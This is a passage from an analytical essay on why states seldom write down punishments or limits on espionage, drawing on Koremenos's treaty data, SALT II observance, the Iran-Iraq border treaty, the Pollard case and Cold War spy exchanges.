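Strong agreements may also be more common than he supposed. In an earlier survey of 100 treaties, he found only 20 with dispute settlement provisions, 12 of them investment treaties. In the title of a 2007 article, Koremenos, who studies a random sample of agreements, put the share at about half.

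### Do treaties say how violators will be punished?

In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) examined 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that only 77, or a third, provided for punishment. These included 47 of the 103 economic agreements and 18 of the 41 on human rights, but only 8 of the 47 on security and 4 of the 43 on the environment. She counted a formal right to complain to the UN Security Council as a punishment provision, so even fewer agreements had specific penalties.

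A missing punishment clause may mean the parties did not need one, or that they preferred to leave punishment unwritten. To distinguish these cases, one team of coders recorded the problems each agreement was meant to solve, and another recorded what the agreement contained. Koremenos then estimated how well the problems predicted a written punishment. A strong incentive to cheat raised the probability by about 30 percentage points on average. A domestic commitment problem, in which a government may later find it hard to do what it now intends, raised it by 42 points. Agreements between two states were about 20 points less likely to include a punishment.

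Koremenos had also expected agreements to include punishments where states find it hard to observe each other's behaviour, but this difficulty had no statistically significant effect. She suggested that states deal with hidden behaviour mainly through provisions that clarify information. That is discouraging for an agreement on spying, because each side wants to keep secret the information the other would need.

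The model classified 84.6 per cent of the agreements correctly. In 14 agreements, it put the probability of a written punishment at 50 per cent or more, but the text contained none. The study treats these as candidates for informal punishment, meaning an unwritten expectation that violators will suffer for it. The figures imply that states wrote the punishment down in roughly four out of five agreements where the model predicted one. Half of the 14 exceptions were human rights agreements. Another was the convention against financing terrorism, which does not mention the Security Council, although the council later adopted a resolution that in effect enforces it.

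The evidence on why states leave punishments unwritten is thinner. In the 2012 draft, the 14 agreements had more politically diverse members on two measures of democracy but not on a third, and a measure based on UN voting showed no significant difference. Differences in power had no significant effect either. The published version of *What's left out and why?* reports that military inequality and differences between regimes are associated with unwritten punishment. A powerful state may prefer to decide case by case whom to punish and how hard, but with so few agreements, the finding could easily change with the choice of measure.

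The sample contains only registered agreements, so it cannot show whether states keep treaties more faithfully than informal promises. A treaty on spying would be a security agreement between two states with a strong incentive to cheat and behaviour that is hard to observe. For such an agreement, Koremenos's estimates imply about a one in four chance of a punishment clause, or about three in four if there is also a domestic commitment problem. This is a rough guide, since she did not study agreements on espionage. Without a punishment clause, the victim would have to retaliate on its own, just as it would under an informal understanding. The treaty's only advantages would then be clearer terms and more damage to a state's reputation if it cheats.

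### The missile limits that outlasted their treaty

At the end of May 1982, Ronald Reagan personally adopted the State Department's conditional promise not to undercut the unratified SALT II treaty. The treaty's limits ought to have been fragile once he became president in January 1981, because he had campaigned against it. Earlier in May 1982 he was still telling reporters that the agreement "simply legitimizes an arms race". He later explained that he had wanted to create a climate for serious talks on arms reductions (Reagan Library, 1986).

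He did not say which parts of the treaty the United States would observe. In practice it stayed within the numerical limits, which required some sacrifice. As new bombers with cruise missiles came into service, the navy dismantled old Poseidon submarines to keep the total within the treaty's limit of 1,320 launchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*.

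The clearest sacrifice came in 1985, when Reagan had a submarine dismantled to give the Soviets more time to correct what he considered violations. He retired two more in 1986, but that is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because the Pentagon drafted a statement for him that November saying he would have kept them if refuelling them had contributed significantly to national security.

Reagan announced on 27 May 1986 that SALT II would no longer guide American decisions. The United States exceeded the treaty's limits on 28 November 1986, when the air force deployed its 131st B-52 equipped for cruise missiles. Government documents and newspaper reports from the time agree on this date, though Lipson placed the deployment in December. Even if the Senate had approved the treaty, it would have expired on 31 December 1985. The United States therefore observed the limits for almost eleven months longer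 than a ratified treaty would have required.

The White House was careful about how it broke the limits. Earlier in 1986 Reagan had ordered his staff to tell him in advance of any step that would exceed them. In Poindexter's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Reagan's advisers proposed a deployment date that would avoid conflict with two NATO meetings in December. They wanted to notify allies and congressional leaders beforehand, and advised that the deployment should "not be portrayed as a major new decision". Officials evidently expected some damage from abandoning a promise that had no legal force.

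The extent of the damage is harder to judge. The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reports that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called the deployment a "major mistake" that would make new arms agreements harder to negotiate. But he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating their countries' medium-range missiles just over a year later, so any loss of cooperation was either small or brief.

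Reagan could also present the breach as a response to Soviet cheating. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the State Department, he gave Soviet noncompliance as his primary reason for ending American observance. His administration accused Moscow of deploying a prohibited new missile, encrypting test data needed for monitoring, and exceeding the permitted number of launchers and bombers. The Soviets rejected the charges and made their own. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) states that both countries honoured the terms until 1986. People still disagree about who complied, even though the text was detailed.

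The promise held as long as it did partly because only its legal status was informal. Negotiators had already spent seven years working out its terms in detail, and satellites could count most of the weapons. In the condition above, R was modest and p was probably close to what it would be for a treaty. The promise may also have required little of the United States, which gave up some ageing submarines and kept building new bombers. Satellites could not monitor an informal limit on spying, and in most cases its terms would not have been negotiated in such detail.

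### The border treaty that Iraq tore up

Iraq and Iran settled their border dispute very formally in 1975. They reached an accord in Algiers in March, signed a treaty with three protocols in June, and added four more agreements in December. Iran gained a boundary along the main channel of the Shatt al-Arab, a river Iraq wanted to control entirely. In return, Iran was to hand back disputed land and stop supporting a Kurdish rebellion in northern Iraq. The treaty described its border provisions as "final and permanent" and ruled out breaching them on any ground.

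On 17 September 1980 Iraq declared the accord null and void, and five days later it invaded Iran, according to DW's *An enduring conflict*. Saddam Hussein, who ordered the invasion, had signed the accord himself as Iraq's vice president, so a change of leadership does not explain the breach.

Saddam Hussein explained his reasons privately the day before the announcement, in a meeting transcribed in the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein and His Advisers Discussing Iraq's Decision to Go to War* (1980). "I am not looking for a legal reason," he told his colleagues. Iraq had accepted the terms in 1975 because it was running out of ammunition. Its air force had been down to three heavy bombs, and the Soviet Union could offer only enough artillery rounds for half a day's fighting. Now that Iraq was stronger, he said, it would take the land back even if Iran had done nothing wrong.

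He still wanted a legal case, which he called a weapon for dealing with Arab and international opinion. His foreign minister presented it to the secretary-general in the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 September 1980* (1980), arguing that Iran had kept Iraqi land, sheltered Kurdish rebel leaders and interfered in Iraq's internal affairs. A clause in the treaty made its parts indivisible, so that violating one was contrary to the spirit of the whole agreement. It was presumably meant to hold the settlement together, but Iraq used it to argue that Iranian violations had ended the treaty.

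Nobody could overlook an invasion, so p was close to 1. The treaty failed because Saddam expected to gain more than he would lose by breaking it. He also thought there was little cooperation left to protect, because he believed Iran's new revolutionary government had already rejected the agreement. Lipson argued that breaking such a treaty virtually rules out useful agreements on other border disputes, but even if he was right, that prospect did not deter Saddam.

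Comparing Iraq's treaty with SALT II shows that the extra harm to a state's reputation from breaking a treaty, rather than an informal promise, can be too small to deter a government that badly wants what the treaty forbids. The comparison does not show that informal promises bind more tightly than treaties, because Iraq wanted territory it considered its own, while the United States was giving up a few launchers it may not have needed.

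### A signed text without clear terms

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations in Moscow on 29 May 1972. The document was meant to set out how the two powers would behave towards each other during détente, the easing of Cold War tension in the 1970s. It was written, public and approved at the highest level, so it ranked well above a tacit rule on Lipson's scales.

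The wording of the *Basic Principles of Relations* (1972) was much weaker than its status. In the opening lines, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, the United States and the Soviet Union cited their obligations under the UN Charter and their desire for peaceful relations. Further on, they promised to "do their utmost to avoid military confrontations" and said they attached major importance to preventing situations that could dangerously worsen their relations, but they did not list any such situations. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* notes that the Soviets drafted the declaration and the Americans accepted it without significant changes, and concludes that it hid the conflicts at the centre of their rivalry without resolving them.

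The political scientist Alexander George called the Basic Principles a "pseudoagreement". Lipson agreed that the document was vague, and added that it wrongly implied that the United States accepted the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence and of competition in other regions. On that point, the document was arguably worse than saying nothing, because each signatory could believe that the other had accepted its interpretation. Governments with only a tacit understanding at least know that they have not settled the details.

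When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington could point to a promise in the Basic Principles not to endanger relations. Moscow could answer that its troops had not confronted American forces and that it had never agreed to stay out of neighbouring countries. Detection was certain, but outsiders could not tell from the text whether the invasion was a breach, so p remained low. Détente collapsed, yet the United States stayed within the SALT II missile limits for almost seven more years. Those limits had no more legal force than the Basic Principles, but they consisted of numbers that each side could check.

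## Why is there no treaty limiting peacetime espionage?

The difficulty of verifying compliance is a common but incomplete explanation for the absence of a treaty on peacetime espionage. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a government has no similar way to count the spies it has failed to catch. However, states often sign treaties even when they have no means of enforcing them.

States did agree on rules for spies in wartime. The Hague Regulations of 1907 define a spy as someone who gathers information in a war zone, secretly or under false pretences, to pass it to the enemy. Soldiers who scout in their own uniform are not spies. An army that catches a spy must hold a trial before punishing him. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 requires that trial to be fair, though the captor may cut off the prisoner's contact with the outside world. These rules protect the captured person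 but do not prohibit gathering any kind of information. The Hague Regulations expressly permit the measures needed to obtain information about the enemy, and according to the Lieber Institute's *International Law and Intelligence Gathering* (2024), British and American military manuals from 1914 already counted espionage among those measures.

No treaty deals with peacetime espionage as such, but a few restrict it in passing. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship crossing another state's coastal waters may not use its right of passage to collect intelligence. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets diplomats find out about their host country "by all lawful means", which excludes breaking into a house to plant a microphone. The host's remedy is to expel the diplomat. Iran accused the American embassy staff it took hostage in 1979 of spying. The International Court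 of Justice ruled in 1980 that Iran could have expelled them or broken off relations, but did not decide whether peacetime espionage is lawful. Forcese (2011), in *Spies Without Borders*, knew of no case in which a state had used the convention's disputes procedure to complain about espionage.

### Three views of the law

Forcese, a Canadian legal scholar, took up the subject because of a court ruling. In 2007 a federal judge refused to give Canada's security intelligence service a warrant to intercept communications abroad, partly because intercepting them without the other state's consent would breach its sovereignty. Forcese pointed out that if the judge was right, many states routinely break international law. He found that scholars disagreed about whether espionage was lawful, unlawful or neither, and concluded that the international community "seems content with an artful ambiguity".

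Forcese's evidence included the disagreement among scholars, but that is weak evidence, since people can disagree about a question that has an answer. Governments' interests provide a better argument. "All states spy, and all want to be free to condemn spying by others," Forcese said in World Politics Review's *Global Insider* (2013). In *Pragmatism and Principle* (2016), he narrowed the area of doubt, arguing that international law does not regulate intelligence collection as such, but that an intrusive method can still breach another state's sovereignty. He thought hacking a foreign server probably does.

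Lubin (2020), in *The Liberty to Spy*, argued that states have a weak right to spy, which he called a liberty. A state does no wrong by spying, but its target has no duty to tolerate it, so a government can run agents abroad and jail foreign agents at home without contradicting itself. The liberty covers only spying that serves national security or promotes international stability and cooperation. A state abuses it by spying for someone's personal benefit, to help companies, to exploit post-colonial relations, or to commit some other unlawful act. On this view, commercial espionage is unlawful even without a treaty. But Lubin's test depends on the purpose of the spying, which the victim often cannot determine.

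Terry (2020), in *The Riddle of the Sands*, considered most peacetime espionage plainly unlawful. He thought lawyers should examine each operation under the ordinary rules, such as the duty to respect other states' territory, instead of asking about "espionage" in general. Defenders of spying reply that every state does it and that long practice can become customary law. But practice creates custom only if states also claim a legal right to it, and Terry wrote that accused states have always kept silent or denied the charge.

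Navarrete and Buchan (2019), in *Out of the Legal Wilderness*, also rejected the argument from custom, but they saw a dilemma, because exempting espionage from international law weakens the law, while applying the law would deprive states of security benefits. Lubin answered that everyone knows states spy, even if the details are secret, and that such open secrets influence how the law develops.

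The American response to the U-2 affair shows how a government can avoid choosing between these positions. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside its territory. Terry quotes the secretary of state, Christian Herter, telling a Senate committee that year that all espionage violates sovereignty. But *Tolerance of International Espionage* (Baker, 2003) reports that Herter also defended the flights, saying the government would be "derelict" if it did not act to reduce the danger of surprise attack.

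If Terry is right, a treaty would mostly repeat a prohibition that states already ignore, but if Lubin is right, it would require them to give up something they are entitled to do. Neither view has had much effect on intelligence services so far. Forcese's interview suggests that people who spy seldom feel any need to consider international law.

### Why governments may want no limit at all

People have proposed treaties against espionage. In 1880 the Institute of International Law, a society of jurists, was drafting a manual on the laws of war. According to Lubin, it considered and rejected a proposal for a treaty to suppress every form of espionage. A law professor in Heidelberg raised the idea again in 1912. In 1988 the American legal scholar Michael Reisman wrote in a newspaper that an accord on spying from embassies would ease tension with the Soviet Union.

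In *Spying for Peace*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Kapp (2007) asked why governments themselves had never seriously proposed such a treaty. His adviser was Duncan Snidal, whose work with Kenneth Abbott on hard and soft law offered one of the rival explanations for informal agreements. Kapp argued from theory and well-known episodes and did not test his claims systematically. But he addressed the question more directly than most published work, and his five reasons cover most of what other writers have suggested.

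He first argued that a treaty would be hard to enforce. A government that catches no foreign agents cannot tell whether its rival has stopped spying or has become better at it. When it does catch one, the consequences for the rival are mild. The rival may have to withdraw a diplomat, leave an agent in prison for a while and endure some embarrassment. Kapp thought that only the loss of sensitive equipment seriously hurt the spying state. These problems do not explain why nobody has signed a treaty, though they are good reasons to expect one to fail. In 1928 governments signed a pact renouncing war with no means of enforcing it, and Koremenos found provisions for punishment in only a third of the agreements she examined. An unenforceable ban on spying would have given governments good publicity while demanding little of them.

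Kapp's second reason is that a treaty on espionage would have a short "shadow of the future", the political scientist Robert Axelrod's term for the prospect of later dealings that keeps rivals from cheating now. He thought no state would believe that its rivals had suddenly given up such an important tool. He added that nothing could lengthen the shadow, because a state either spies or does not.

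This explanation is the least convincing of the five. Rival intelligence services confront each other for decades, and they can stop some kinds of spying while continuing others. Axelrod himself recommended dividing large bargains into small pieces. A promise not to recruit agents inside the other side's intelligence service would be one such piece.

The danger of complying alone is a stronger reason. A state that gave up espionage while its rivals carried on would know much less about them than they knew about it. Public sources could not easily make up the loss, because governments rarely publish their military plans and other states have reason to doubt what they do publish. The danger is greatest under a total ban, since a government that only stopped tapping the telephones of foreign leaders would lose one source among many.

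Kapp also observed that strong states would lose more from a ban than weak ones, because they spy more widely and have more means of checking what they learn. Terry quotes the legal scholar Matthew Waxman, who made the similar point that US planners may be reluctant to accept tight limits because the United States is especially good at getting into foreign computer systems. But a powerful state could press for a limit that suited it. Lubin warned that some scholars' reading of the law already favours powerful states, because it allows interception from a distance, which is expensive, and forbids sending agents abroad, which poorer states can afford. The inequality explains why strong states would oppose a general ban, but not why they have never proposed a narrow one that favours them.

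### Does spying keep the peace?

Kapp thought the most important reason was that spying can make war less likely. States often have reason to hide or misrepresent their intentions, and a government that cannot find out what its rival intends may assume the worst. If the rival is peaceful, successful espionage will reassure that government. Kapp concluded that states which want peace tolerate some spying on themselves, though they would never admit it. He thought they tolerated spying on the location of military bases and weapons, but not on blueprints, the names of agents or detailed war plans.

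His evidence for this tolerance is thin. He inferred it partly from how mildly governments treat diplomats caught spying, but those governments may just fear that the other side will expel their own diplomats.

The argument about stability is also hard to reconcile with the argument about complying alone. The table shows what one state gains in each situation, under two assumptions about what spying does. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

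| If spying mainly... | Both hold back | Both spy | It spies, rival holds back | It holds back, rival spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| threatens | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| reassures | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Whether spying mainly threatens or mainly reassures, each state does better by spying, whatever the other does. If spying mainly threatens, both states end up with a payoff of 2 when they could have had 3, so they would benefit from a treaty if they could trust each other to keep it. If spying mainly reassures, both end up with 3, and a treaty would leave them worse off. The danger of complying while the other state spies explains why states might fail to get a treaty they wanted. The argument that spying promotes stability implies that they do not want one, so enforcement hardly matters.

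Which row is closer to the truth probably depends on the secret. In Baker's example of useful spying, American U-2 photographs confirmed in 1962 that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba, after an informant in the Soviet military had supplied drawings of similar sites in Russia. Without that warning, President Kennedy would probably have had less time and fewer choices.

Terry rejected the whole argument. He pointed out that states have spied throughout the past two thousand years and still fought many wars, and that faulty intelligence helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first point proves little, since nobody knows how many wars there would have been without spies. The second is harder to answer. Kapp cited the same war to show what happens when states know too little about each other, but the invading governments had been spying on Iraq for years and still reached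 wrong conclusions.

Terry's other objection, that much espionage has nothing to do with preventing attacks, is more damaging. States also spy to learn about each other's trade policies and peaceful diplomacy, and use the information to gain an advantage. Lubin cites the intelligence scholar Michael Herman, who warned that intrusive collection may also make the target feel more threatened and become more secretive, which invites more intrusion. The stability argument therefore justifies some spying on military deployments and intentions, but it does not explain why states have not banned the rest. Kapp left commercial espionage out of his thesis.

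### Spying as a help to other treaties

Baker argued that espionage makes it easier for states to reach and keep security agreements. Before negotiations, it can show a hesitant government that the other side is serious. During negotiations, it helps each side understand what the other wants, which may change from month to month. Once a treaty is in force, spies can check what inspectors miss.

Official inspections usually follow a timetable, so the state under inspection can prepare for them. India was able to hide the preparations for its 1998 nuclear test because it knew when foreign satellites would pass overhead. Satellites also cannot show what is inside buildings or what ministers are planning. Baker added that legislators who worry about sovereignty may accept only weak inspections, and that a government may sign a treaty anyway if it knows its intelligence service can do some of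 the checking.

The practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, supports him. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, notes that intelligence from member states helped the agency deal with undeclared enrichment in Iran and undeclared plutonium in North Korea. This help is informal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that no nuclear arms treaty requires intelligence agencies to share what they know, and that they do so voluntarily and inconsistently.

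Baker probably went too far in claiming that states would hardly make security agreements without espionage. He defined espionage narrowly, as deceitful collection by human agents, but in one of his own examples, the test ban of 1963, the United States relied on seismic stations, aircraft and satellites outside Soviet territory to monitor compliance. His argument still shows that a broad treaty against espionage could weaken the treaties states already have. Such a treaty would also be hard to check without spying, since a government would want agents inside the other side's intelligence service to tell it whether the spying had stopped.

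### What makes a treaty worse than an informal limit?

Almost all the reasons given so far count against tacit and secret limits as much as against treaties. A state that fears complying alone should fear it just as much when the promise is unwritten, and any limit that reduces spying also reduces the reassurance it can give a rival. Yet the United States and Israel signed secret accords about what each would tolerate. Kapp's reasons help to explain why limits on spying are rare, but they cannot explain why states keep the few limits they have informal.

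Kapp's only argument about form, made in a single sentence, is that a formal rule would tacitly recognize an activity that states do not officially acknowledge. The literature also suggests that a treaty would need definitions that reveal how each side spies, and that it would open secret services to inspection. None of these three arguments rests on records of a government rejecting a draft treaty for that reason.

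The argument that a treaty would require states to admit to spying is weaker than it appears, because states can forbid something in a treaty without confessing to it. Nobody treats signing the UN convention against torture as an admission of torture, and states have joined the Law of the Sea Convention without embarrassment even though it restricts intelligence collection by passing ships. Many states also already acknowledge their intelligence services in the public laws that set them up.

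A partial limit on espionage is awkward because it implies that whatever it leaves out is acceptable. If two governments publicly agreed not to tap the telephones of each other's leaders, everyone would conclude that they considered ministers and generals fair game. They would then find it harder to express outrage when a general's telephone was tapped. States lose more by giving up the freedom to condemn spying than by admitting that they do it. This problem arises because the limit is public. A summit statement with no legal force would also cause it, but a secret accord would not. The problem counts against treaties because modern treaties are almost always public.

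A more serious problem is that there is no agreed definition of espionage. Lubin remarked that there seem to be almost as many definitions of intelligence as experts. His own has five parts and covers human agents, intercepted signals and satellite images. Kapp's also includes satellites, but Baker's excludes them.

A vague ban would lead to the kind of argument that ruined the Basic Principles of 1972. A precise ban would have to list methods. A government that asked its rival to stop using a technique would reveal that it knew about the technique, and if it insisted on an exception for one of its own methods, it would reveal that method. Technical change would also make the list out of date, as Lipson's account of flexibility predicts.

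Negotiators could avoid part of this problem by defining the limit by target or purpose. A ban on spying on embassies, for example, reveals nothing about either side's microphones. The rest of the problem affects every explicit understanding, including secret ones, because the rival still reads the text, and each service most wants to hide its methods from that rival. A tacit understanding therefore has an advantage here over both a treaty and a secret accord.

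The fear of inspection seems misplaced, because a treaty does not have to provide for it. States have accepted very intrusive inspections in other fields. Under START I, the American–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 1994, inspectors stayed at certain facilities around the clock and examined every vehicle large enough to carry a missile, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). They could look for missiles without learning everything else about the factory. Inspectors in an intelligence headquarters would have to read files on living agents to check whether any had broken the rules. No service would agree to that, so a treaty on espionage would almost certainly contain no inspections. Without them, it would lack the feature that made the Chemical Weapons Convention possible and would offer little that an informal text could not.

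The three arguments show that a treaty has drawbacks for states that want to limit espionage, but most of these come from the treaty being public and explicit rather than from its legal force. Ratification is a separate obstacle because it involves a Senate vote and public debate.

### Treaties that protect some spying

Some treaties permit states to monitor each other in certain ways. The best-known examples are clauses on national technical means of verification, a diplomatic term for the satellites, radars and other instruments with which one state monitors another from outside its territory. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately hide things from them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial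 Superintelligence* notes that the INF Treaty of 1987 on medium-range missiles, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 and the New START treaty of 2010 have similar clauses, and it copies the ABM Treaty's wording into its own proposal.

These clauses marked a considerable change, because Moscow had once regarded aerial reconnaissance as espionage. By 1972 both superpowers had satellites, which do not enter a country's airspace, and neither would have accepted limits on missiles without some way to count them.

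The clauses also show how negotiators can avoid two of the objections to a treaty on spying. They protected the satellites without describing them. The United States did not publicly confirm that it photographed other countries from space until 1978, six years after it signed the ABM Treaty. The vague term worked because both sides knew roughly what it covered and wanted the same thing. A vague term would be much riskier in a prohibition, because each side would want it to cover as little of its own activity as possible.

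Lawyers disagree about what arms control treaties imply for other spying. Terry reasoned that states would not need to grant each other explicit rights of inspection if such conduct were already lawful. That reasoning makes sense for inspectors who enter another country, but less for satellites. Baker thought many methods of verification were legitimate without special permission, and stressed that no arms control treaty specifically legitimises espionage.

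None of the four treaties is in force today. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, the test-ban treaty has never taken effect, and New START expired in February 2026. The end of the ABM and INF treaties did not lead Washington or Moscow to attack the other's satellites. Each would have lost too much if the other had done the same, and a tacit understanding is supposed to work through that shared risk.

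The Open Skies Treaty went further, because it let states fly over each other's territory. President Eisenhower had proposed something like it in 1955, and two years later he offered to exchange ground observers. Soviet leaders suspected a trick and rejected both offers. Eisenhower sent U-2s instead, and after the Soviets shot one down, the State Department cited the rejected offers in its defence. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and 24 countries from NATO and the former Soviet bloc signed the treaty in March 1992. It took effect in January 2002, after Russia and Belarus ratified it.

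The treaty requires members to open their entire territory to observation flights. Quotas prevent any member from making more flights over others than it accepts over its own territory, and every member can buy copies of the photographs. Kapp called the treaty the most expansive effort states had made to build trust through openness, and said it was widely accepted and uncontroversial.

The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. Russia followed in December 2021. The remaining members, most of them European, have kept the treaty in force. The two states that left had the best satellites and therefore needed the flights least, which fits Kapp's argument that limits and permissions affect strong and weak states differently.

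Open Skies succeeded for a time because it avoided the main problems with a treaty on espionage. The host knew when each aircraft was coming and what equipment it carried, so there was nothing to detect and no secret method to define. For the same reason, it could replace only a small part of what spies do.

### What became of the proposals of 2013

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how widely the agency and its partners collected communications around the world. That September, Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, told the UN General Assembly that American surveillance breached international law. The United States had targeted her own communications and those of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel.

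Germany had already proposed a treaty in July 2013, a protocol on digital privacy that would be added to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on such rights. The proposal failed. Germany also tried and failed to reach a bilateral understanding with Washington on spying. In November, Germany and Brazil introduced a draft resolution at the General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are not binding.

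The United States and its closest intelligence partners worked to soften a UN General Assembly resolution titled "The right to privacy in the digital age". The draft expressed concern about human rights violations that might result from surveillance, including surveillance of people abroad. The final version referred to the "negative impact" that surveillance might have on human rights. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2013. The resolution called on states to review their surveillance laws and asked the UN's human rights chief for a report. In 2015 the UN Human Rights Council created the post of special rapporteur on privacy.

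These steps drew more attention to privacy at the UN, but they did not limit spying between governments. The resolution concerned the rights of individuals, and states still disagree about whether human rights treaties protect people outside a government's territory. The Lieber Institute adds that China, one of the largest collectors of intelligence, is not a party to the covenant.

The episode fits Kapp's point about strong and weak states quite well, because governments with less capacity for surveillance asked for a rule and the most capable ones weakened it. It is less clear that Brazil and Germany wanted a general limit on espionage. Both had intelligence services, and a resolution on privacy let them condemn American surveillance without promising to stop spying on other governments.

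## What informal limits on spying have existed, and did they hold?

The evidence for informal limits on spying is uneven. Archives and leakers have released documents about a few of these limits. The evidence for the rest comes from court cases, journalists' sources and the memoirs of retired officers, who may want their profession to look more honourable than it was.

### The United States and Israel

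Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* covers only one espionage case, the understanding that began with the secret American–Israeli accord of 1951, and does so in a single footnote. Neither government seems to have published the text. The journalist Wolf Blitzer described the understanding as "barring covert operations against each other", though he objected mainly to paid agents. The two sides apparently observed a looser rule than the one they had agreed.

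"Normal cheating" takes place in that gap. Suppose an Israeli attaché in Washington questions an American engineer about radar over lunch. The FBI could ignore it, have someone warn him quietly, or insist that he go home, and the Israelis would learn from its choice how much the Americans would tolerate. But if the FBI does nothing, the Israelis can't tell whether it tolerates such lunches or never noticed this one. A service that gets away with small violations will probably take silence as permission. Blitzer wrote that American law enforcement officials had long suspected Israel of "playing fast and loose" with the understanding, but the United States evidently did not respond strongly enough to make the limit clear.

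The case of Jonathan Pollard tested this understanding. Pollard, a civilian analyst in US naval intelligence, began passing classified documents to Israel in 1984 and soon took money for them. In November 1985 he drove to the Israeli embassy in Washington seeking refuge, but guards turned him away and the FBI arrested him outside. His handlers worked for Lakam, a small unit in Israel's defence ministry that collected scientific and technical secrets, rather than the Mossad, the CIA's usual partner.

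Israel apologised and said that Lakam had acted without authority. Any government can use that excuse when its promise is informal and only a few people know of it. Pollard's defenders also argued that he had mostly handed over material about Arab states and Soviet weapons. A declassified 1987 CIA damage assessment largely supports them, finding that the Israelis had shown no interest in American military plans or equipment. The argument did not help him much. The understanding, as Blitzer described it, limited how a service could obtain secrets, and Pollard was a paid agent inside American intelligence. A judge sentenced him to life in prison in 1987.

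Washington could have punished Israel by ending the exchange of intelligence, but it would have lost a valuable source on the Middle East. Pollard was the one mainly punished. Israel disbanded Lakam and returned some of the documents, and the two countries' services kept working together. In 1998 Israel acknowledged that Pollard had been its agent. During peace talks that year, its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, pressed President Clinton to free him, and the CIA director, George Tenet, reportedly threatened to resign if Clinton agreed. Pollard stayed in prison until November 2015, thirty years after his arrest.

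The case made the limit on paid agents much clearer. No comparable case involving later conduct seems to have reached an American court. The closest is probably that of Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon analyst who pleaded guilty in 2005 after sharing secrets with pro-Israel lobbyists and an Israeli diplomat. The lack of cases may mean that Israel stopped recruiting agents, or only that it became more careful.

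Eavesdropping seems to have continued on both sides. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2015 that Israel had spied on American nuclear talks with Iran, and that Washington found out by intercepting Israeli officials' messages. Israel denied spying on the United States.

### Captured spies and the trade in them

Rival states have customs for dealing with each other's captured spies, though they have never had an accord like the one of 1951. Kapp listed five customs, which he described as unstated and inferred from public cases. A captor may keep and study any equipment it seizes. A spy whose capture becomes widely known can expect to go home after a decent interval, in an exchange or after some sort of apology, but one whose capture stays secret may spend decades in prison or be executed. Where the spying took place also matters, since collecting information from international waters or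 airspace breaks no law.

Kapp's remaining custom, that the spying state suffers no lasting punishment, is more an observation than a rule. His reliance on publicly exposed cases is also a weakness, because they can reveal little about what happens to spies whose capture stays secret.

A host country may expel intelligence officers who pose as diplomats but not arrest them, so informal customs matter only for spies without that cover. In June 1957 American agents in New York arrested one such spy, a KGB colonel named Vilyam Fisher, who gave his name as Rudolf Abel. His lawyer, James Donovan, asked the judge to spare his life, partly because the Soviet Union might capture an American of similar rank and the government might then want someone to exchange. The judge sentenced him to thirty years in prison.

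James Donovan had argued that the Soviet spy Rudolf Abel should be spared execution because the United States might later need to trade him for a captured American, and he was right. After Soviet forces shot down the U-2 pilot Francis Gary Powers in 1960, a Moscow court sentenced Powers to three years in prison and seven of hard labour. Donovan went to East Berlin to negotiate, officially as a private citizen so that Washington could disown the talks if they failed. On 10 February 1962, after Powers had been held for 21 months, the two governments exchanged him for Abel on the Glienicke Bridge, between West Berlin and Potsdam.

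Each exchange gave both sides more reason to expect another. In June 1985 the Eastern bloc released 25 prisoners on the same bridge in return for four of its own spies. In 2010 the United States sent home ten Russian agents, most of whom had been living under false identities, and Russia freed four prisoners. In August 2024 seven countries took part in an exchange of 24 people in Ankara, then the largest since the end of the Cold War.

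One of the four prisoners Russia freed in 2010 was Sergei Skripal, a military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Governments had generally assumed that an exchanged spy was safe. In March 2018 someone poisoned Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. More than twenty countries expelled well over a hundred Russian officials, a far stronger response than espionage usually provokes. The exchanges still resumed, because each side held people the other wanted.

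The more persistent problem is that states never agreed on who counts as a spy, and trading captured spies gives governments a reason to arrest foreigners who are not spies. In August 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet physicist at the United Nations who had no diplomatic immunity. A week later the KGB arrested the American reporter Nicholas Daniloff, and within about a month both men were free to go home. The Ankara exchange followed the same pattern. Russia gave up Evan Gershkovich, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter it had convicted of espionage in July 2024 on charges that Washington called baseless. It got back Vadim Krasikov, who was serving a life sentence in Germany for a murder in a Berlin park.

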